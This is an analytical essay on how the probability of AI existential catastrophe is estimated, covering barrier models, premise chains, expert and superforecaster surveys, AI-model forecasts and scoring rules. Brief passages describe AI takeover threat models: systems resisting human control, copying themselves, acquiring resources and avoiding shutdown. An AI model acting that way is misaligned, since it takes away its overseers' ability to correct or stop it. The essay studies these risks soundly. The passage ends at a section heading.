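The pessimist and the strong optimist differ ninefold on each barrier, but 6,561-fold on the risk of destruction. (The paper applies that figure to the chance of survival by mistake. Survival differs only about threefold, from 34% to 99.99%.)

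Cappelen and his co-authors think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. They see a problem with each barrier. Many talented people, backed by large sums of money, are working to avoid a technical plateau. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but each country would gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with us for resources or resist our attempts to control them. Oversight would have to work for the next few thousand years, the period the paper considers. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, humanity would have only a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 years.

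A low estimate requires a lot of confidence. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of stopping AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the risk at or below 5%, alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau occurs, because 0.2 × 0.25 is 5%. Anyone who dismisses stories of AI catastrophe as speculative is relying on a story of survival that may be just as speculative.

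The moderate optimist's 6% depends on how many barriers the author divides the problem into, so it is not a neutral answer for someone who knows nothing. With three barriers at 50% each, the risk would be 12.5%, and with five it would be 3%. Carlsmith's six premises at 50% each would give 1.6%.

### What the commentaries added

Several philosophers replied to the paper. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the survival method tends to overestimate the risk because it may leave out some ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People do not control the systems in this scenario, so it does not count as oversight in the ordinary sense. Adding an entry for "any other way to survive" would not solve the problem, since nobody can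 estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

Carlsmith's method has the opposite weakness, because it misses some ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung therefore proposes using the survival method for an upper bound on the risk and Carlsmith's method for a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would be wrong.

This works only if both calculations concern the same event and use sound inputs. Carlsmith's estimate stops in 2070, while Cappelen and his co-authors look thousands of years ahead. They also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people a good deal of freedom. A bad guess about a listed route can also matter more than an omitted route. For example, a "lower bound" calculated from Kokotajlo's numbers would be far above an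 "upper bound" calculated from the strong optimist's.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, and they are willing to add a fifth way to survive. They doubt that the overestimate is large. They argue that if we list the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the probability of each, we will get a fairly good idea of whether the friend will come. But we know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, and we have no such experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

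Another critic, Rory Svarc, pointed out that countries have conflicting goals yet rarely destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence depends on each side being able to hurt the other, which people might not be able to do to a far more capable AI. A third critic, Kate Vredenburgh, raised the possibility that humanity survives but lives badly for a very long time, with the harm building up slowly. The paper's definition of destruction excludes this outcome, so counting it would raise the estimate.

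*What are the odds? Risk and uncertainty about AI existential risk* (Grossi, 2025) argues that the barriers are linked. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half the possible methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, they fail when alignment fails, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the original 6.25%. If other methods depend on a successful ban, so that only a third of the original methods remain, the risk is 10.4%.

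The original formula already allows for such links, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Grossi argues that 50% is a poor choice for the last probability, even for someone with no other information.

His second argument is that an incomplete list of ways to survive is a poor basis for an estimate. Adding a fifth entry for unknown ways to survive, with a 50% chance, halves the risk to 3.1%. If that entry turns out to contain four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Since we don't know how many possibilities there are, Grossi thinks there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range, and he classes this as Knightian uncertainty. He adds that an attempt at one barrier can weaken another. For example, a ban that failed after several years might leave safety researchers with outdated methods just as powerful systems arrived.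 Multiplying the probabilities of four separate barriers doesn't account for this.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought his method was biased towards low answers, a problem they called the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if we divide it into enough steps and give each a moderate probability.

One reason estimates from multi-step arguments can be too low is that people don't take the earlier steps as given when they judge the later ones. Six steps at 50% each have a product of 1.6%. But if the later steps mostly follow from the first, so that each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or 30%. Carlsmith's fifth premise should be judged for a world in which companies have built and used AI systems that are hard to make safe, and some have already caused serious harm. That world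 has probably handled AI badly so far, which is a reason to expect it to go on doing so. A reader who ignores this and asks only whether people would let machines take over will give too low a figure.

Another cause of underestimates is reluctance to assign probabilities close to 100%. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who cautiously assigns 85% to each step gets 38%.

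Extra steps can have the same effect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers closely related topics but lists as a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding such a step does not distort the estimate if we raise the other probabilities to match, but this is easy to forget.

In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide a claim can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. A vivid story of an AI takeover may seem likely as a whole even though it depends on six uncertain events. As a check, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. This test is sensible because anyone whose estimate changes with the number of steps has made a mistake.

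Soares did something similar with only three steps. He gave 85% to APS systems arriving in time, 95% to safe ones being hard to build, and 95% to catastrophe after that, which multiply to 77%. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both men worried about the fallacy, and both gave much higher estimates than Carlsmith. Soares also disagreed with Carlsmith on substance, so we can't attribute the whole difference to method.

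Leaving out routes to catastrophe also lowers the estimate. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, described Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound because his premises include a fair number of assumptions and other scenarios could end as badly. Lifland gave 30% for catastrophe through the six premises and about 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way, so by his estimates the other routes add about 5 to 10 percentage points.

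A larger disagreement is over whether catastrophe or survival requires many conditions to be met. Soares thought survival does, and Lifland had a similar complaint. Suppose four safeguards each have a 60% chance of working, independently of each other. If any one of them is enough to save us, the risk is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If we need all four, the chance of survival is 0.6⁴, or 13%, and the risk is 87%. Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories both treat one safeguard as enough, since catastrophe requires every premise to hold in the first case and every barrier to fail in the second.

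### When the average is not the typical value

The estimates so far give each step a single probability. Alex Bates, a health economist by background, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that doing so hides something important. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at about 15% if very capable AI was invented.

A two-step example shows the effect. Suppose we don't know whether the probability of each step is 10% or 90%. We think the two values equally likely, and learning one would tell us nothing about the other. There are four equally likely cases:

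| First step | Second step | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The average risk is 25%, the same as if we had used 50% for both steps. But the median is 9%, and in three of the four cases the risk is well below the average. One low probability is enough to make the product small, and a high probability for the other step can't offset it because no probability can exceed 100%.

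Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an argument adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that very capable AI had been invented. The average answers ranged from 57% for the step in which humanity loses power to 97% for strong incentives to build the systems. Multiplying the averages for all the steps gave a risk of 18.7%. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to study why we see no alien civilisations. The risk was below 3% in just over half of Bates's artificial forecasts and 50% or more in about 5%. His headline estimate was 1.6%.

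Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. The arithmetic is correct, but there is disagreement about what follows from it. The figures from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show the same gap, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%.

For a single decision, the average is the right number to use. Suppose four urns each hold 100 balls, of which 1, 9, 9 and 81 are red. If someone draws a ball from an urn picked at random, the chance of red is 25%, even though three of the four urns have fewer than 10 red balls. A person deciding how much to pay for insurance against drawing red should use 25%. Bates's result does not lower that figure.

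The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very small values much more influence than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 50% and 0.01%, the ordinary mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. A commenter on the essay complained that the main text did not make this choice clear enough, and Bates called the criticism fair. He also granted that the Future Fund might not be very uncertain about its own estimates, in which case the effect would barely apply to them.

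Mixing answers at random can also make the average risk too low. It combines one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next, although people who worry about one step often worry about the others. If the two steps in our example always had the same value, the risk would be either 1% or 81%, and the average would rise from 25% to 41%. When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the separate steps. This effect may explain the gap, but so could the multiple-stage fallacy.

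It is also doubtful that we can infer which worlds are likely from a collection of opinions. If 38 of 100 forecasters think a risk is tiny, it does not follow that we have a 38% chance of living in a world where it is. The method also assumes that catastrophe requires every step in the chain, so any error in the chain carries over to its estimate, just as a safety report's small probability depends on its argument being sound.

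Bates's work is more useful for deciding what to find out. If most of the average comes from a few very dangerous possibilities, we gain a lot by learning whether we face one of them. He found that the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI that already had some power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failing to contain it at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. They agreed with the others on most of the remaining steps.

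### What risk models now put numbers on

More recent work tries to replace some of these judgements with data. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe two tasks that belong together, setting out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They found that most published figures are based on neither. AI companies mainly measure what their models can do, but test scores are at best an input to a risk estimate because they give little information about who would misuse the ability, against whom, or with what result.

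The most developed models deal with cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a method from researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. The method starts with historical data on attacks carried out without AI. Experts, and in some trials language models simulating experts, then estimate how an AI system with a given score on a hacking test would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage done. A computer draws thousands of values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damages.

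As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each make 5 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $506 million. In the published models, AI helps attackers across the types of attack studied. In some it makes new attacks possible, and in others it mainly lets attackers work faster or lets less skilled people take part.

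Another approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on those feeding into it. The aim is to estimate the chance that harm crosses a preset limit, which could then trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the model. The network can represent links between variables that simply multiplying probabilities misses, and it can include defenders as well as attackers. But it can't easily represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence. It also needs many inputs. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables requires 1,024 probabilities.

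Linked steps are therefore a problem for these models, as they are for Carlsmith's argument. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume that none are, an assumption that modellers rarely justify. The data also have gaps. Records of software flaws usually don't show whether an attacker used AI, and as AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, it will be harder to know what attackers could have done without it.

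Researchers have written increasingly detailed scenarios of AI systems escaping control, but they have few methods for ranking these scenarios or assigning them probabilities. Nobody has a list of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as reactor engineers had for valves, and there is no historical rate of AI takeovers to start from. The new models can estimate a range for next year's ransomware losses, but there is no data they can use for Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which his reviewers' answers ranged from 0.5% to 95%.

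## AI catastrophe: estimates from surveys, tournaments and AI forecasters

Researchers can ask many people for their overall probability of an AI catastrophe, instead of breaking an argument into steps, and let each person decide how to arrive at it. The answers are still judgements, but having many of them lets researchers check, for example, whether the wording of the question changes the answer and whether people who disagree move closer together after talking.

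### A survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Most of them answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

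| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for the second probability was twice as high as for the first, though it should not have been higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but the groups were random and large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a specific danger probably made it seem more likely. The 100-year limit had little effect, which could mean that people expect most of the risk to fall within a century, or that they paid little attention to the date.

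The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. With 1,321 answers, the standard error of the 16.2% mean is about 0.6 percentage points. The mean is therefore a precise measure of what the respondents believe, but the standard error doesn't measure how accurate those beliefs are. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most respondents share.

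Other questions in the survey were even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues count such differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and note that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting.

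The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a similar 2022 survey, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, but the medians for extinction or disempowerment were still 5% and 10%. Respondents may have thought that governments' growing interest in AI safety offset the faster progress. 5% and 10% may also be the round numbers people choose for something unlikely but serious.

We also don't know what the 85% who did not take part would have said, and results can depend heavily on who answers. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in the survey of researchers. The question was worded slightly differently and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to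 attend.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students to find which beliefs tend to go together. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and were more worried. The least worried people knew the least about AI safety research. Field suggests explaining the basic concepts better, but the correlation doesn't show that learning them makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to study the subject.

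### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. They first made forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams, with cash prizes for explanations teammates found useful. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for the later dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

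A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The nuclear figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those for all causes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These are the medians for 2100:

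| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was smallest for nuclear risk and largest for AI. The experts' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was only twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons was more than seven times as high, almost the same ratio as for AI. Much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction came from uncertainty about nuclear winter. So the groups were closest where history provides the most evidence, and disagreed more when they had to judge a stage that nobody has observed.

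The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen by 2100 and 0.8% from an engineered one. They thought extinction was more likely from an engineered pathogen (0.01%) than from a natural one (0.0018%). Toby Ord's broader estimate of 3% for engineered pandemics is 300 times their 0.01%. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction from biological risks too. The institute asked these questions in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information.

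People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is, rather than about AI. The choice of experts may also have mattered. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

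Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain only some of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' was a little over twice as high.

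The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded compared with other risks. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share in their final answers.

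Four months of discussion changed few minds. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger describes a kind of unproductive exchange in which an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would reply that it was only one philosopher's opinion.

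In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since their forecasts for 2100 would not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Some participants blamed the format instead. Slow exchanges of written comments made it hard to explore disagreements, and about half of the experts dropped out.

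### Sceptics and worriers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive discussion that the institute held with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were people the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how common either view is.

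The participants read background material, debated online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

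Not all of this small movement came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress (GPT-4 had come out in March). Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. The final medians are so far apart that at least one must differ by more than a factor of 12 from the probability the evidence best supports.

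The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Of about 250 ideas, one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it did not happen, which they thought far more likely, they would have to lower their estimate to be consistent, but only to about 0.09%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

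Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Very bad outcomes included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, as well as extinction.

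The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI. That difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because the groups also disagreed about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group started from a different reference class, the many large animal species that died out after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments like Carlsmith's, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

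Some sceptics who gave low estimates were still concerned about the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of an AI disaster killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

### Changing the answer format

The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%. People have little practice with probabilities this small, and an experiment with the American public suggests that how they are asked to answer can affect their estimates more than anything they know about the risk.

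Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates online. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the probabilities of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

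The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Karger says that in later work the institute removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

This doesn't make the lower answers more accurate. If mass extinctions happen once every 30 million years, the chance that one begins by 2100 is about 1 in 390,000. A mass extinction might not kill every human, but an answer of 1 in 15 million for human extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and AI, is nearly 40 times lower. The public's answers in both formats are probably of very little use as estimates of the risk.

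The experiment's implications for experts are less clear. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried it on them or on superforecasters. The effect should be smaller in both groups, because they work with probabilities more often than the public does and many of them already had firm views. But even a small fraction of the effect could matter. If a different format reduced the AI experts' 3% estimate by a factor of ten, it would fall to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

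### The expert panel in 2026

AI has changed so much since 2023 that the earlier surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The best recent human forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and other fields. The project also surveys superforecasters and the public.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe of the size used in the tournament. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 4.2% and 10%, so AI accounts for roughly half of the risk the experts see this century.

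The institute also asked for forecasts under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
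| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's overall estimate is 2% by 2050, compared with 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. If these were the only two possibilities, the estimate would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Someone who gives rapid progress a higher chance can accept the panel's conditional forecasts and still reach a higher overall risk.

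The institute has also asked experts about the rapid scenario directly. As *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched AI progress. That is different from a 23% probability of rapid progress, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute's report first presented the figure as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the wording after readers objected.

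Slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk fivefold, even if the panel's forecasts for 2050 are right. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies and weaker regulation, which could cause some of the extra risk. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

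The panel's estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The institute asked different people each time, and the tournament drew heavily on effective altruists, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Superforecasters are sometimes more pessimistic than experts. For a much smaller AI disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050), the panel's median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

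Forecasts from a wider public are in the same range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI systems through its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard that gathers new forecasts from four leading models every week. Each model searches the web, then gives a probability with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four probabilities. At the launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

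This table compares the models' first forecasts of an AI catastrophe with the human medians for one of the same size:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

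The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models' forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause were 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100, about twice the expert panel's. Nearly all of that difference comes from AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves roughly 2.5% for all other causes by 2050 in the models' forecasts and 2.2% in the experts', though medians don't subtract exactly. The models' AI forecasts for both years are close to those the experts gave for rapid progress, so the difference may simply reflect an expectation that AI will advance faster.

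The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so at least three of the four must have given 4.5% or more. The models agreed much more closely than the sceptics and the concerned group did with each other, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between four people who had worked separately. The institute allows only one model from each family, but two of these come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They were probably trained on much of the same text, and they can read the same web pages, including the results of the institute's surveys. A mistake shared by those sources may therefore appear in all four forecasts.

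There is some reason to take the models seriously as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best models did about as well as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts used for comparison date from July 2024.

Models can also answer far more questions than people have patience for, which makes it easier to see what a forecast depends on. The institute asked each model how its estimate would change if AI abilities improved faster over the following six months than it had forecast. Under that assumption, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

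Weekly forecasts should also let readers see how the estimates respond to events. But the dashboard uses the highest-scoring models available, so the models will change as companies release new ones. If Opus 5 had been replaced in September by a model that gave 7%, the median for 2050 would have risen even though nothing in the world had changed. To separate the effect of new evidence from that of new models, the institute would need to keep asking the old models for a while after adding the new ones.

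## Whether forecasters of rare events can be tested

The Forecasting Research Institute cites AI models' accuracy on ordinary questions as a reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophe, and superforecasters earned their reputation on the same kind of question. These questions concern events such as elections and price changes, and most have an answer within months. A good record on them helps in judging forecasts of rare events only if it is evidence of how accurate a forecaster's very small probabilities are.

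### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 5% of the second. Both are calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps people decide which days to take an umbrella.

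A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it can tell these two apart. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is:

(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and her rival averages 0.085.

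The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast of rain scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains, and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

Both rules are proper, meaning a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70% but says 90%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

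The Brier score and the log score treat small probabilities very differently. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considers an area where the true chance of a strong earthquake is 0.1%. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 0.3%, because zero is closer to the truth. Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the earthquake happens.

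### How many forecasts it takes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster overestimates rare events, the error is "simply empirically undetectable" under any scoring rule. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each would need to make about 100 million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

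These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. F might get many questions with probabilities near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly. F's real advantage is tiny and appears on only 1 question in 100, so it takes a huge number of questions for this luck to average out.

Forecasting tournaments can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99 questions in 100, and their scores on those would cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the calculation that follows is our own. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. On a question with a true probability p below ε, F's expected lead in log score is:

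p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, this comes to ε/4. The variance of the lead on one question is roughly p (ln(p/ε))², which also averages ε/4. After n of these rare-event questions, F's expected lead is therefore nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations:

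√(nε/4) = 1.645, so n ≈ 10.8/ε

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,000 questions if every true probability is below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly, only 1 question in 100 is that rare, and the total is about 100,000. The same method gives slightly lower numbers for the Brier score:

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, all probabilities | 100 million | 1 trillion |
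| Same for both, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

A large overestimate shows up even sooner, and detecting it doesn't require a rival forecaster. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happens, either the forecasts were too high or something with a probability of only about 5% has occurred (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049).

Testing forecasts of rarer events takes more questions. With a floor of 0.01%, the comparison needs about 100,000 questions even if all of them are below the floor, but the number of events that have to happen stays at about five. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme values, such as a bank's largest daily losses. The effective sample size is the number of times the outcome goes beyond a forecast, and more days help only because they bring more such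 outcomes.

According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the extremes. A forecaster could be right about floods up to ten metres and badly wrong about the chance of a thirty-metre flood, and the error would barely change her expected score. Forecasts of around 1% can still be tested, but success with them doesn't show that a forecast of one in a million is reliable.

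### Mistakes in reading a short record

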